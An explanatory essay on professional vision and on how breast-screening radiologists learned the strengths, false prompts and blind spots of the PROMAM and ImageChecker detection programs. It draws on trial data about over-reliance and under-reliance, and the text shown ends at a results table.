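# Professional vision and how clinicians learn the strengths and weaknesses of an AI system

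## What professional vision is, and what it means to rely on an AI system correctly

Professional vision is the trained, shared way members of a profession see and interpret what they work on. An archaeologist sees the trace of a house in a patch of dirt that a farmer would assess for growing crops. The anthropologist Charles Goodwin named this way of seeing in *Professional Vision* (1994) and argued that it belongs to communities of practitioners more than to individual minds.

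Sociologists of medicine have since used the concept to study clinicians who work with computer systems, such as programs that mark suspicious areas on an X-ray, alarms that predict a dangerous infection, and language models that answer questions about a diagnosis. One early study, *Healthcare technologies and professional vision* (2003), was about a detection tool for breast X-rays. Clinicians who use such a system for a while come to know, or think they know, what it catches, what it misses and what it marks for no good reason. These beliefs matter because every system is right on some cases and wrong on others, and somebody has to decide each time whether to go along with it. How clinicians form these beliefs is a separate question from whether the beliefs make their decisions more accurate.

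### Coding, highlighting and drawing maps

Goodwin filmed students at an American archaeological field school and taped broadcasts of the 1992 trial of four Los Angeles police officers for beating a motorist, Rodney King. In both of these very different settings, he found people sorting the material in front of them into a profession's categories (coding), marking parts of it to make them stand out (highlighting), and turning it into maps, charts or annotated pictures (graphic representation).

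Archaeologists use a coding scheme to describe dirt. Each student at the field school had a form with categories for the colour, consistency and texture of the dirt she dug up, and had to taste a sample to judge how sandy it was. For colour, the students used the Munsell chart, a book of standard colour patches with viewing holes beside them. The student lifts some dirt on a trowel, wets it, holds it under the holes and looks for the nearest match. Matching takes judgement, because the patches are glossy and dirt is not, and many samples fall between two patches. Two students with the same dirt and the same chart can disagree. A coding scheme directs the student's attention to particular features of the earth, such as its exact colour, and the finished form records the category she chose but leaves out any doubt she had about it.

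Highlighting is simpler. When a wooden post that once held up a roof rots away, it leaves a stain of slightly different colour in the earth, which archaeologists call a post mold. The stain is hard to see, so whoever finds one scratches a line around it with a trowel. The line shows colleagues where to look and helps convince them that there is something to see, since an outlined patch looks more like an object than a blur of browns does. Goodwin adds that the category and the evidence support each other. The idea of a post mold lets archaeologists see scattered patches of colour as one thing, and the patches, seen that way, count as evidence of a post mold. When a detection program marks a suspicious area of an X-ray, the mark (called a prompt) is much the same kind of highlighting, although many programs don't explain their marks as a colleague could.

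The article's best-known scene illustrates graphic representation. Two people are mapping the layers of soil in the wall of a square pit. Sue, a student, measures, and Ann, her professor, plots the points on graph paper. Ann asks for the ground surface "to about ninety". Sue moves her tape towards the 90 mark, but before she has given a number, Ann tells her that she is doing it wrong and that she wanted points all the way along, up to ninety. Sue hesitates, and Ann explains that she should measure wherever the slope changes. Sue knows what a change in slope is but still puts her tape in the wrong place, because the definition does not tell her what counts as one in this particular wall of dirt. So Ann moves over and points to the spot "where it stops being flat", and then to the next ones.

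That exchange contains most of Goodwin's argument about learning. Ann could correct Sue because she could watch what Sue was doing, and she had reason to watch because she could not draw her map until Sue gave her a usable measurement. Their shared work revealed what Sue did not know. The standard Ann applied was shared across the profession. Any competent archaeologist should be able to find the same points, including the many who will never meet Ann or Sue. Goodwin calls professional seeing answerable, meaning that colleagues can demand that a member of the profession see properly and can tell when she has not.

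A footnote in the article is more relevant to machines than anything in the main text. Only the dots on such a map are measurements; somebody drew the lines between them afterwards. Competent archaeologists know this, and sometimes they discard the lines and work from the dots alone. Because they know how the map was made, they know which parts of it they can rely on.

### A way of seeing that others can contest

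On 3 March 1991 a bystander videotaped police officers beating Rodney King with metal clubs after they had stopped him for a traffic violation. At the first trial the prosecution treated the tape as an objective record that needed no explaining. The defence played the same tape and taught the jury how to look at it. Its experts used a coding scheme from the police academy, in which officers escalate force if a suspect is aggressive and reduce it if he cooperates. One expert used the scheme to divide the beating into ten separate uses of force, each with its own escalation, de-escalation and "assessment period". Sergeant Charles Duke, the defence's expert on the use of force, pointed to King lying face down on the screen and coded a bend in his leg and a slight rise of his buttocks as the beginning of aggression. A defence lawyer mounted enlarged frames from the tape on a display more than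 a metre long and covered them with transparent sheets that outlined King's body in white, much as archaeologists outline a feature in the soil with a trowel.

Duke had the right to say all this because he was a policeman. When the prosecutor asked him what King was perceiving at that moment, he said that he had never been a suspect and did not know. Unlike police officers, the people they beat have no profession that can supply expert witnesses to their way of seeing.

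The jury acquitted all four officers. The prosecution had disputed what particular movements meant, but it had never challenged the idea of searching the tape for aggression movement by movement. Prosecutors did challenge it at a federal trial a year later, and Goodwin and Goodwin describe the alternative they offered in *Contested vision* (1997). They argued that King's leg jerked because muscles jerk when a metal club hits them, and that the officers standing by looked like men watching a beating, not men braced for an attack. This jury convicted two of the four. The comparison is limited because the charge had changed and the second jury heard King testify, but it does show that two groups of laypeople could see different events in the same tape.

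Duke's way of seeing was professional in every sense Goodwin gives the word, so professional vision is not necessarily accurate. A profession can train its members to see the same thing and hold them to it even when they are all wrong.

Goodwin also contrasts two kinds of learner. The jurors listened for weeks, could not question the experts, and could handle the videotape themselves only once they were alone in the jury room. Sue used the tape measure herself, with a teacher beside her who could see her mistakes. A clinician with a new AI system is somewhere between them, because she handles the material herself every day but may have nobody beside her to correct her.

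### Reading a mammogram

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. It flattens a three-dimensional organ into a two-dimensional picture of density, so overlapping strands of normal tissue can look like a tumour or hide one. *Human Factors in Computer-aided Mammography* (1999), Hartswood's doctoral thesis, draws on fieldwork in six British screening centres with readers, the clinicians, usually radiologists, who interpret medical images. The national programme then invited women aged 50 to 64 every three years. After a first visit, readers recalled 6.4% of women for further tests, and the programme found cancer in 6.3 women per thousand, so nearly everything a reader looked at was normal.

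At a first screen, radiographers take two pictures of each breast, compressing it diagonally for the oblique view and horizontally for the craniocaudal view. Much of a reader's work is comparing the two. A patch that looks dense on the oblique film but spreads out and disappears on the craniocaudal is probably a composite shadow, a chance overlap of normal tissue. Finding the same spot on both films takes skill because the tissue shifts between pictures. One reader swung a pen in an arc from the nipple to work out where a lesion should be on the other film. Another used the rule of thumb that composite shadows appear more often on oblique films, so a suspicious density on the craniocaudal is more worrying. When there are films from an earlier visit, readers also look for change. One reader could not tell whether a probable lymph node was new or had simply fallen outside the earlier picture,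 so he laid the two films back to back on the viewer to see whether they covered the same area, and eventually recalled the woman.

Readers call the close examination of a suspect feature "undressing" it, or picking it to bits. Some tumours have fine lines radiating from them, but strands of ordinary tissue can cross and look similar. The reader tries to trace each line through the suspect patch and out the other side. One reader explained a decision not to recall a patient by saying that "all lines seem to go through it rather than be drawn towards it".

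Readers judge calcifications, which are tiny deposits of calcium, in a similar way. *Holding AI to Account* (2022), a paper by Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield that draws on the British screening fieldwork, describes benign ones as usually larger and coarser, often round, with smooth margins. The ones that suggest cancer are very small and easy to overlook against dense tissue. Hartswood adds that they typically sit in a tight cluster and vary in size and shape. Calcified arteries and specks of dust or talcum powder on the film can be mistaken for them. Readers also consider context. One told Hartswood that she was letting an opacity go because the breast was full of others like it, and that she would probably have recalled it if it had been on its own. She could not have got that judgement from a list of signs, just as Sue could not work out where to put her tape from a definition of slope.

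Many centres used double reading, in which two readers examine every case. In four of the six, a recall by either reader was enough to bring the woman back; one centre sent disagreements to a third reader, and one had the two readers discuss them. The readers also left each other notes on the screening form about features they had noticed and judged harmless. They wrote "BT" for breast tissue and "NRC" for no real change since the last visit. On a form that Procter and colleagues reproduce, the first reader wrote "new" and the second replied "BT I think, HRT related", attributing the change to hormone replacement therapy. Such notes make a reader's seeing answerable in Goodwin's sense, because they show that she saw the feature and let someone competent to disagree see her opinion of it. Hartswood, Procter and colleagues, in *Performance management in breast screening* (2002), argue that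 the notes help keep readers' performance within acceptable levels. The thesis had made the more cautious claim that the notes may help keep readers' thresholds for recall within a manageable range.

Double reading was also the closest thing radiology had to AI advice before AI. The second reader can see the first reader's opinion, which may be right or wrong, and the readers in the study worried about this a good deal. Some tried not to look at the first reader's decision until they had made their own. Others read several cases before turning to the forms, which had the same effect. Hartswood reanalysed figures for three radiologists from a published trial and found that the more often a radiologist read second, the larger the share of cancers that radiologist caught. The first reader's marks may have helped the second reader find cancers she would have missed, or the radiologists may have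 differed in skill. Three radiologists are too few to tell which.

The readers also knew their own habits and one another's. One said she was poor at spotting distortions of the breast's structure. Another thought she recalled more women than her experienced colleagues did. A third complained that meetings to settle disagreements had been a waste of time, because each reader had a favourite kind of abnormality and held out for it. Knowing which kinds of case a reader tends to get wrong means knowing that reader's error pattern. Clinicians had this kind of knowledge about people and about oblique films well before they needed it about software.

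Psychologists study the same experts through experiments that isolate what a trained eye and brain can do alone. According to ecancer's report *Radiologists detect breast cancer in blink of an eye*, researchers showed radiologists mammograms for half a second each, and the radiologists picked out the abnormal ones at better than chance levels. Hartswood objects to treating expertise as something that resides in the expert's brain and that a laboratory can call up on demand. Nishizaka's encyclopedia entry *Professional vision* (2024) states the sociological position that seeing is something people do with their bodies, with each other and for a particular task, rather than an event in an individual mind. The two approaches conflict less than this suggests. A half-second experiment can show that a glance carries information, but it doesn't cover the use of the pen, the old films or the note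 to the second reader, which come after the glance and determine whether a woman gets a letter. Fieldwork can describe in detail how readers reach a shared judgement, but finding out how often that judgement is correct requires counting.

### Relying on a system correctly

The usual counts are sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or program correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly leaves alone:

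sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives)

The screening figures above give a rough specificity. Of 1,000 women at a first visit, readers recalled 64, and about 6 of those had cancer. The other 58 were false alarms among roughly 993 healthy women, so specificity was about 94%. Sensitivity cannot be calculated from these figures, because nobody yet knows which of the women sent home had a cancer the readers missed.

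At a given level of skill, a reader can improve one of the two measures only by worsening the other. A reader who recalls patients at the faintest doubt will catch more cancers but also raise more false alarms. Researchers therefore often plot the trade-off as an ROC curve and use the area under it as a single score for how well a reader or a program separates diseased from healthy cases.

These numbers are for a judge working alone. When a clinician has advice from an AI system, what matters is how well her use of the advice matches its quality.

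| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct override |

Over-reliance, which psychologists also call automation bias, means accepting wrong output. The absence of a flag counts as output, so over-reliance includes cases where the system flags nothing and the clinician, reassured, overlooks something she would otherwise have found. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct output. Calibrated reliance means following the system when it is more likely than the clinician to be right and overriding it when it is not.

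The table sorts decisions by their outcomes, but calibrated reliance depends on how likely the system was to be right when the decision was made. A clinician who follows a system on cases where it is nearly always right will occasionally make a mistake by doing so. That decision belongs in the over-reliance cell, even though the policy behind it was sound. A single bad outcome is therefore weak evidence of how well someone relies on a system.

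Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 scans and answers yes or no for each. It is right on 96% of the 800 common cases and 66% of the 200 cases of less common kinds, which makes it right on 90% overall. The clinician is right on 85% of both groups.

| What the clinician does | Common cases right (of 800) | Other cases right (of 200) | Total right (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 768 | 132 | 900 |
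| Never follows it | 680 | 170 | 850 |
| Follows it on common cases only | 768 | 170 | 938 |
| Follows it on the other cases only | 680 | 132 | 812 |

If the clinician knows only the overall figures, 90% for the AI and 85% for herself, her best policy is to defer every time, and her own reading then adds nothing. Knowing the error pattern raises the pair's accuracy to 93.8%, better than either can manage alone, without any improvement in her reading or the software. The last row shows that a clinician who has the pattern backwards ends up with 81.2%, worse than reading without the system. Smaller confusions also reduce accuracy. If she wrongly overrides the AI on a quarter of the common cases, she loses 22 of the 38 extra correct answers.

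In principle, the clinician could do better still. When she and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. If their mistakes were independent, a clinician who always knew which to believe would be right about 98.5% of the time. She can learn from the AI's error pattern which kinds of case to doubt, and examining the feature in front of her may show whether that doubt applies. She is unlikely to reach 98.5%, because cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too, but there is still plenty of room for professional vision to improve her accuracy.

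The example is simpler than clinical practice. It assumes that the clinician can recognise which sort of case she has, and that seeing the AI's answer doesn't affect her own judgement, which the second readers in the screening centres clearly doubted. It also counts all errors alike. In a screening population with 6 or 7 cancers per thousand women, a program that never flagged anybody would be right more than 99% of the time but would find no cancer. A real calculation therefore has to treat missed disease and false alarms separately.

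Clinicians also need some way to learn an AI system's error patterns, and Procter and colleagues point out that its performance can vary with the type of lesion, the data and the setting, and can drift over time. A clinician can probably learn within weeks what a program marks for no reason, but work with it for years without finding out what it misses. Readers see false alarms at every session and can dismiss them on the spot. A program that overlooked one cancer in ten, however, would miss about one per 1,600 women at first screens. Unless a reader happened to find that cancer unaided, the clinic might learn of it only when the woman fell ill or came back three years later. Even then, it may be unclear whether the cancer was missed or developed after the screening. Hartswood cites a review of 167 cancers that appeared between screening visits, which found that readers had wrongly passed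 26% of them, while 51% had developed since the last film.

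## PROMAM in Scotland: radiologists learn to predict a detection program

In the late 1990s five radiologists in Edinburgh read mammograms with a program called PROMAM, and after a session or two some of them could look at a film and guess what the program would mark. For *Prompting in practice*, Hartswood, Procter and Williams (1998) counted the radiologists' decisions and also interviewed them after reading sessions to record how they learned the program's tendencies.

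PROMAM, short for "prompting for mammography", came from the Royal Observatory at Edinburgh and Edinburgh University's computer science department. It analysed scanned X-ray films with two algorithms, one for clusters of calcifications and one for masses with blurred edges. It then printed a small copy of the films with an irregular outline around each suspected cluster and an ellipse around each suspected mass. The developers meant these prompts only to show the reader where to look, and she had to judge from the film what was there. They did not intend the absence of a prompt to mean anything.

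### Guessing at the rules

The team ran two smaller studies before the main trial. In the first, four radiologists read films at three rates of prompting and once without prompts. Earlier laboratory work had suggested that prompting helps only if there are at most one and a half times as many false prompts as true ones. The Scottish radiologists tolerated many more, and said that false prompts helped them make sense of the program. Williams (2001) reports in *Methodology for taking a computer-aided breast cancer screening system from the laboratory* that at the lowest rate they seemed to lose interest and neglect the prompts.

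Readers see so few cancers that they would learn about the program very slowly if they could learn only from the cancers it marked correctly. But when the program marks a harmless patch that a reader had also stopped to consider, she has some evidence that it responds to the kinds of things she looks for. Hartswood compares such prompts to the notes that readers leave each other on the screening form.

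In the other early study, three radiologists said aloud what they made of each prompt in 144 cases. They knew very little about how the program worked. Hartswood and Procter (1999), in *Computer-Aided Mammography*, found that they assumed it had medically sensible reasons for its prompts. One radiologist wondered why it had marked one lymph node and not others, decided there must be a reason, and accepted the prompt. Some concluded that PROMAM could detect asymmetry, a difference between the two breasts that is occasionally a sign of cancer. But it never compared the breasts. Its mass algorithm often marked dense patches of normal tissue by mistake, and since breasts are naturally uneven, some of those patches had no counterpart on the other side. The radiologists could mistake these coincidences for evidence that it detected asymmetry. Nothing on the prompt sheet could correct a wrong theory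 the way Ann corrected Sue's use of the tape measure.

Calcified arteries caused the most confusion. PROMAM would mark one stretch of an artery but not another stretch, although to a radiologist both were the same harmless finding. The algorithm looked for bright specks close enough together to count as a cluster. Early calcification shows up as a broken line, and the fragments satisfied this rule, whereas a continuous line usually did not.

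Hartswood and colleagues write that a program can be deterministic without being "observably deterministic". A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. An observably deterministic program also responds the same way to things its users consider alike. PROMAM followed fixed rules, but it looked erratic because those rules depended on differences that radiologists had no reason to notice. One radiologist found part of an explanation when she suggested that a marked stretch of artery stood out more because it lay against dark fat.

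Somebody who knew the clustering rule could have quickly explained the puzzle of the arteries. Other inconsistencies are harder to explain because image algorithms can react to variations too slight for a person to see. Hartswood doubts that training could ever explain these inconsistencies completely enough to be useful, and concludes that designers should make the algorithms less sensitive to such variations.

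### The trial

For the main trial, the researchers wrote a training package, an early form of what developers now call onboarding. It explained both algorithms with example cases and listed common causes of false prompts, such as calcified arteries, damage at the edge of the film, skin folds, and blood vessels crossing the chest muscle. It also described what PROMAM would probably miss, including masses wider than 3.5 cm and tumours that consist of radiating lines with no central mass. The researchers told readers to use prompts only as cues to examine a place, and to decide what a feature meant from the film alone. Readers kept a two-page summary beside them throughout the trial.

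All five readers at the centre took part, with screening experience ranging from eight months to 22 years. The researchers took 2,002 cases from the archive, 102 of them proven cancers, and divided them into twenty sets of about a hundred. Two radiologists read each set separately, one with prompt sheets and one without. The reader with prompts had to examine the films, then lift the reporting form to see the prompt sheet underneath, before recording her decision.

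PROMAM made many more false prompts in the trial than its developers had measured on their own test films.

| Algorithm | Cancers correctly marked, development tests | Cancers correctly marked, trial | Cases falsely prompted, development tests | Cases falsely prompted, trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcifications | 90% | 93.8% | 25% | 54% |
| Masses | 80% | 72.9% | 50% | 66% |

An average set of a hundred cases included about four correctly marked cancers, but more than half the cases had a false calcification prompt and two thirds had a false mass prompt, so most of the work of using PROMAM was dismissing prompts.

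The trial was also an unusually good place to learn because about one case in twenty was a cancer, roughly eight times the rate at first screening visits. But the researchers had left out 14 of the 18 available cancers that appeared as distortions of the breast's structure, because PROMAM was not designed to find them. Hartswood points out that the readers therefore had little chance to see the program fail on such cancers, and may have formed too good an opinion of it.

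### What the readers learned

After the trial the readers estimated how many of the cancers PROMAM had marked. Their average estimates were 90% for calcifications, 71% for masses and 80% overall, and the true figures were 93.8%, 72.9% and 81.4%. The estimate for calcifications is not very impressive, since it matched the figure they were given in training. For masses, however, the training figure was 81%, and they correctly lowered it. They had no official figure for the overall rate, but averaging their other two estimates would have given about 80%.

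The radiologists learned to predict PROMAM after each had seen between 12 and 36 cancers with prompts. Williams suggests that they must have drawn on other cases as well, and the interviews support her. The radiologists noticed when PROMAM failed to mark something they had looked at twice, whether or not they thought it was cancer. One complained that it had missed a growing mass of about 15 mm, which she said was well within the size limit. She was using the training to distinguish a real failure from a case the program was not designed to catch.

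The readers could see most of the program's failures because they found most of the cancers themselves. PROMAM failed to mark 19 of the 102 cancers correctly, and the readers working with prompts recalled 14 of those anyway. Both the program and the reader missed the other five, so the reader had no way of knowing about them.

False prompts were much easier to learn. Readers came to recognise them by their shape, position and how often they occurred. Prompts in a line usually meant a calcified artery. Ellipses along the edge of the chest muscle were rarely worth worrying about, and outlines at the bottom edge of the film usually came from damage to the film.

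Readers also found kinds of false prompt that the training had not covered. Three reported calcification prompts where they could see no calcium, and one of them (reader C) also listed long mass prompts beside the chest muscle where no vessel crossed it. These discoveries could in principle have been added to the training. Hartswood and colleagues expected readers to come to know PROMAM's behaviour better than its developers did, because they would see many more cases. But readers could not work out from the prompts alone why PROMAM behaved as it did, so readers and developers would have to keep talking.

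When a reader can't explain a prompt, she may be looking in the wrong place, or looking in the right place and missing something. She can safely attribute the prompt to a quirk of the program only after ruling out both. Reader C was unusually reluctant to dismiss prompts this way. In three of her four prompted sessions, she said she could not understand between 21% and 40% of the prompts, while reader E, the newest of the five, never put the figure above 20%. Reader C took almost two hours for each set, while her colleagues usually took less than one. She missed only one of the 46 cancers she saw in the whole trial, but five readers are too few to tell whether her caution about prompts contributed.

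### Anticipating a prompt and dismissing it by type

Some readers began to predict prompts before they lifted the form. Reader C said after her first prompted session that she was beginning to guess what PROMAM would mark. Reader B would look at a film and think "I bet it's going to prompt for that", and estimated that she was right about half the time. If the prompt was there, she could forget about it straight away. Another reader was sometimes surprised by a prompt and sometimes by the lack of one. Nobody tested the readers' predictions against the prompt sheets.

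Hartswood and colleagues distinguish this kind of anticipation from dismissing a prompt by its type. A reader who anticipates a prompt has already found the feature on the film and judged it harmless, so she doesn't need to look again when the prompt appears. A reader who dismisses by type sees outlines in a row on the prompt sheet, concludes that they mark an artery, and may go back to the film only briefly or not at all. Both habits save time and depend on knowing the program, but only anticipation ensures that the reader has examined the tissue.

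Dismissing prompts by type is dangerous because a cancer can lie where prompts are usually false. Reader E said that the program was "crying wolf" at the bottom edge of the film, that she sometimes didn't bother to look, and that "it would be awful if there was a lesion there one day". The training had probably encouraged this habit. It had listed the typical positions of false prompts to help readers interpret them, but the researchers had not foreseen that readers would use the list to decide which prompts to look at.

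The researchers therefore wanted future training to encourage anticipation, and wanted developers to focus on eliminating false prompts with a regular shape or position. Hartswood also suggests giving all prompts the same shape, which would remove the clues that let readers dismiss them without examining the marked feature. The advice is sensible, but the trial did not compare the accuracy of the two habits. Anticipation also has a weakness, because a prompt that a reader expected will not make her reconsider a feature she has wrongly judged harmless. Prompts can still help with features she has overlooked, since she will not expect them, but at PROMAM's error rates most unexpected prompts were false as well.

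### Settling doubtful cases

The readers also used prompts as a second opinion, which the training had told them not to do. In 11 of the 16 interviews after prompted sessions, they said prompts had affected at least one decision about recalling a woman. Some of these prompts had helped in the way the developers had hoped. Reader C said a prompt had shown her a cluster at the edge of a film when she was probably losing concentration. In other cases the reader had already seen the feature but could not decide about it. Reader B recalled one woman because PROMAM had marked the place, and said she would probably have let it go otherwise. She also found it reassuring when there was no prompt, but said this "might just be falsely reassuring sometimes".

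Reader E compared a prompt to a colleague pointing at part of a film, which makes her suspicious because the colleague already is. Second readers had the same worry about seeing the first reader's opinion. The training seems to have added to the problem for her. When she met a mass prompt in dense tissue that matched none of the listed causes of false prompts, she wondered whether the program had detected something she could not see, and went along with it. The researchers had no evidence that PROMAM could detect anything a radiologist could not, and it also had difficulty with dense tissue. Reader E gave seven of the 16 interviews and had only eight months' experience, so her habits may be over-represented in this evidence.

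The recall decisions provide a check on what the readers said. For women whom only one of the two readers had recalled, the researchers looked at whether PROMAM had marked the feature that worried that reader.

| | Feature marked | Feature not marked | Total | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled only by the reader with prompts | 35 | 34 | 69 | 50.7% |
| Recalled only by the reader without prompts | 31 | 65 | 96 | 32.3% |

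Readers without prompts never saw the sheets, so their 32.3% shows how often a reader and the program would pick the same feature anyway. If prompts had no influence, a difference at least as large as the one in the table would occur by chance less than 2% of the time (p=0.017), so the prompts probably did influence decisions. The percentages alone don't show whether the prompts drew attention to features that readers had overlooked, as intended, or swayed decisions about features they had already seen. The measurement was also slightly uneven, because readers with prompts recorded for themselves whether a prompt was correct, while a member of the PROMAM team and a radiologist decided this afterwards for the other recalls.

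The raw counts are more informative than the percentages. Both groups recalled about the same number of women for marked features, 35 and 31, but the readers with prompts recalled only about half as many as the other group for unmarked ones. This suggests that the prompts mainly made readers more relaxed about features PROMAM had not marked. Some readers recalled more women than others, and they did not divide the prompted sessions equally, which may explain part of the difference.

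The counts in the table match, to within one case, those that Williams gives for the women without cancer. The table therefore appears to cover only false alarms, which would not show that the readers relied on the program too much. Among the 1,900 women without cancer, readers with prompts recalled 134 and readers without prompts recalled 163. The difference was statistically significant, but only barely after Williams adjusted for who read which set. If the absence of a prompt from PROMAM did reassure the readers, it may have spared some healthy women further tests.

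Readers found almost the same number of cancers with prompts (91 of 102) as without them (92). PROMAM had correctly marked six of the 11 cancers that the prompted readers missed, so in those six cases the error was under-reliance. Nobody knows why the readers passed them over, and dismissal by type is only one possibility. Reader E missed four of the six, but she had difficult sets, and colleagues who read the same films without prompts did only slightly better. Williams calculates that accepting all six prompts would have raised detection with PROMAM to 95%, but this assumes that readers could have accepted the correct prompts without also accepting more of the wrong ones.

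The other five missed cancers had no correct prompt, and false reassurance may have contributed to the misses, but a hundred cancers are too few to tell. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting this kind of harm because it left out most of the distortions, the cancers for which an absent prompt is most misleading.

The readers understood PROMAM's accuracy better than its effect on them. Most thought that prompts had helped them catch more calcifications and had made no difference to their false alarms, but the readers found no more cancers with prompts and recalled fewer women. Hartswood suggests that readers easily remember a cluster they would have missed without a prompt but don't notice a small change in their confidence.

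Hartswood and Procter thought readers' understanding would keep changing as they built up what the two called a biography of the system's behaviour. Williams designed a trial with 100,000 women in six centres to measure PROMAM's effect on cancer detection, but it never took place. British researchers later tested another prompting tool, and *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on screening mammography* reports no significant improvement in readers' sensitivity or specificity.

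## The ImageChecker in British breast screening: what readers believed about the tool and what it did to their decisions

That later British trial used the ImageChecker, a commercial program from the Californian company R2 Technology. Like PROMAM, it placed its prompts on a printed copy of the films. Sociologists watched readers work with it, and other researchers counted the readers' right and wrong decisions, so we can directly compare what readers believed about the tool with how it affected their decisions.

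### A trial with no average effect

Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, tested the tool with 50 readers at five English screening centres between January 2001 and July 2002. Thirty were radiologists, 15 were radiographers trained to read films as well as take them, and five were breast clinicians, doctors who specialise in breast disease. They all read the same 180 cases, including 60 cancers. Screening had detected 40 of the cancers. The other 20 were found between screening visits, and a panel of radiologists reviewed the earlier films and concluded that the original readers had missed them.

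Each reader went through the cases twice, once with prompts and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. Before starting, they learned how often the tool usually placed prompts and saw examples of cases where it often went wrong. They were told to study the films before looking at the prompts.

The tool made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. Taylor and colleagues then ran another test designed to favour the tool. A reader had once missed each of the 44 cancers in that test, and the researchers gave preference to cancers the tool had marked. Among 35 readers, sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and specificity from 86% to 87%, but neither change was statistically significant.

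An average effect close to zero can mean that readers ignored the prompts, or that the prompts improved some decisions and made others worse. The fieldwork made the first explanation unlikely.

### Repair and biography

The sociologists spent about a month in total observing and filming readers, both in the trial and in everyday screening. They asked readers to think aloud and later reviewed the difficult cases with them. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) combines these observations with a new analysis of the trial's data.

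Readers worked hard to understand what a prompt meant. A reader who saw that a marked patch was only a composite shadow would often also explain why the tool had probably marked it. Hartswood, Procter and colleagues (2003), in *‘Repairing’ the Machine*, call this work repair. A prompt marks a place on the film but comes with no reason, so the reader has to supply one before she can act on the prompt or dismiss it. Readers in the study occasionally admitted that they had no idea why the tool had marked something.

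Procter and colleagues describe two successful repairs. One reader, using the film alone, looked at a whole row of markers and found that they were all on "innocent things". Another recognised a mark as an artefact, a flaw in the image, and added, from memory of earlier cases, that the tool often marked the edge of the film.

The researchers call the accumulation of such memories a biography of the tool. Over time, readers came to believe they knew what the tool would and would not mark, and they read with that in mind. Like the readers who used PROMAM, they often said they had expected a particular prompt and had already judged the feature harmless.

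In discussions after the trial, readers said the tool drew their attention to subtle signs they might otherwise have missed, and that its consistency made up for individual human weaknesses. They also complained that it placed a distracting number of false prompts, often on noise or obviously benign features, and that it failed to mark features they considered obvious.

Slack, Procter and colleagues argue in *Suspicious Minds* that users' trust in such a tool depends partly on whether they can make sense of its behaviour. If so, even an inaccurate biography can make a reader comfortable with a tool. The trial's data provide a way to check whether a biography is accurate.

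### How much the tool could have helped

Without the tool, readers made 2,994 decisions about women with cancer (50 readers times 60 cancers, less six missing records). They got 741 wrong, so their sensitivity was about 75%. Of those errors, 314 involved cancers that the tool marked correctly. If readers had accepted every correct prompt and never been misled by a wrong or missing one, they would have avoided all 314 errors, and sensitivity would have risen by about 10.5 percentage points (314/2,994).

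That is a generous upper limit, because such a reader would also have to know which prompts were correct, and the tool had placed at least one false prompt on 99 of the 120 healthy cases. The actual readers achieved much less.

| Cancers | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked by the tool | 314 | 279 |
| Not correctly marked | 427 | 445 |
| All | 741 | 724 |

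With the tool, readers made 35 more correct decisions on the cancers that it marked, about a ninth of the possible gain, and 18 fewer on the cancers that it didn't mark. Either change could be due to chance.

Alberdi and colleagues got a clearer result by comparing each reader's decisions about the same case with and without the tool. Most of the paired decisions matched, so they looked only at pairs in which one decision was right and the other wrong. For cancers that the tool had not marked correctly, readers were wrong with the tool and right without it in 89 pairs, and the reverse in 73. The odds that a change was for the worse were 89/73, or 1.22. For correctly marked cancers, the odds were 113/147, or 0.77. (The paper prints 0.73, which appears to be a slip.) Dividing 1.22 by 0.77 gives an odds ratio of 1.58.

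In other words, when a decision changed, the odds that it changed for the worse were 58% higher if the tool had got the cancer wrong. The calculation leaves out the large majority of decisions, which stayed the same, so it doesn't mean that readers made 58% more errors. A ratio this far from 1 would arise by chance less than 3% of the time, so readers' decisions probably depended on whether the tool was right. The ratio is weaker evidence that wrong output did harm, because a split of 89 to 73 could easily be luck. Readers also change their minds between readings for reasons unrelated to the tool. On 113 occasions they did worse with a correct prompt than without it.

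The effect was much clearer for healthy women. In the 21 healthy cases where the tool placed no prompts, readers wrongly recalled the woman in 15.5% of decisions without the tool and 9.7% with it. They apparently took the absence of prompts, correctly in these cases, as a sign that nothing was wrong.

The same data show that readers were clearly right about the tool's false prompts, though they also dismissed some correct prompts as false. They were too hopeful that the tool would make up for human weaknesses. Unaided readers missed 14% of the cancers that the tool marked correctly and 57% of those that it did not, so it tended to fail on the same cancers they did. In the earlier worked example, a clinician gained from knowing an AI system's error pattern because the system was weak on cases where she was strong. The ImageChecker's errors overlapped too much with the readers' own for that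 to work well. It could still help a reader whose attention had lapsed, but it helped less with cancers that were hard to see.

Readers were right that the tool missed obvious features, but, as with PROMAM, their complaint covered only the failures they could see. When using the tool, they made 445 errors on cancers that it had also failed to mark correctly, and they could not add these cases to their biography of it.

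### No prompt as evidence of no cancer

The tool missed so few of the cancers in the trial that the results could not show how readers responded to its misses. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The tool had marked ten of the cancers correctly, placed prompts only in the wrong places on 11, and placed no prompts on the other nine.

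Twenty readers from the original trial read the new set with the tool. The researchers did not tell them that the tool would perform worse than before, and tried to make the set look like a continuation of the trial. The readers' sensitivity was only 52%. Either the tool had misled them or the cancers were unusually hard to detect, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to examine the same films without the tool. Their sensitivity was 68%.

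Six of the most experienced readers in the unaided group then looked at the films again, knowing where the cancers were. Based on their judgements, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films and excluded them. Sensitivity for the remaining 24 was 61% with the tool and 73% without it.

| What the tool had done | Cancers | Sensitivity, readers with the tool | Sensitivity, readers without it |
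|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Placed prompts only elsewhere | 9 | 55% | 67% |
| Placed no prompts | 5 | 33% | 54% |
| All | 24 | 61% | 73% |

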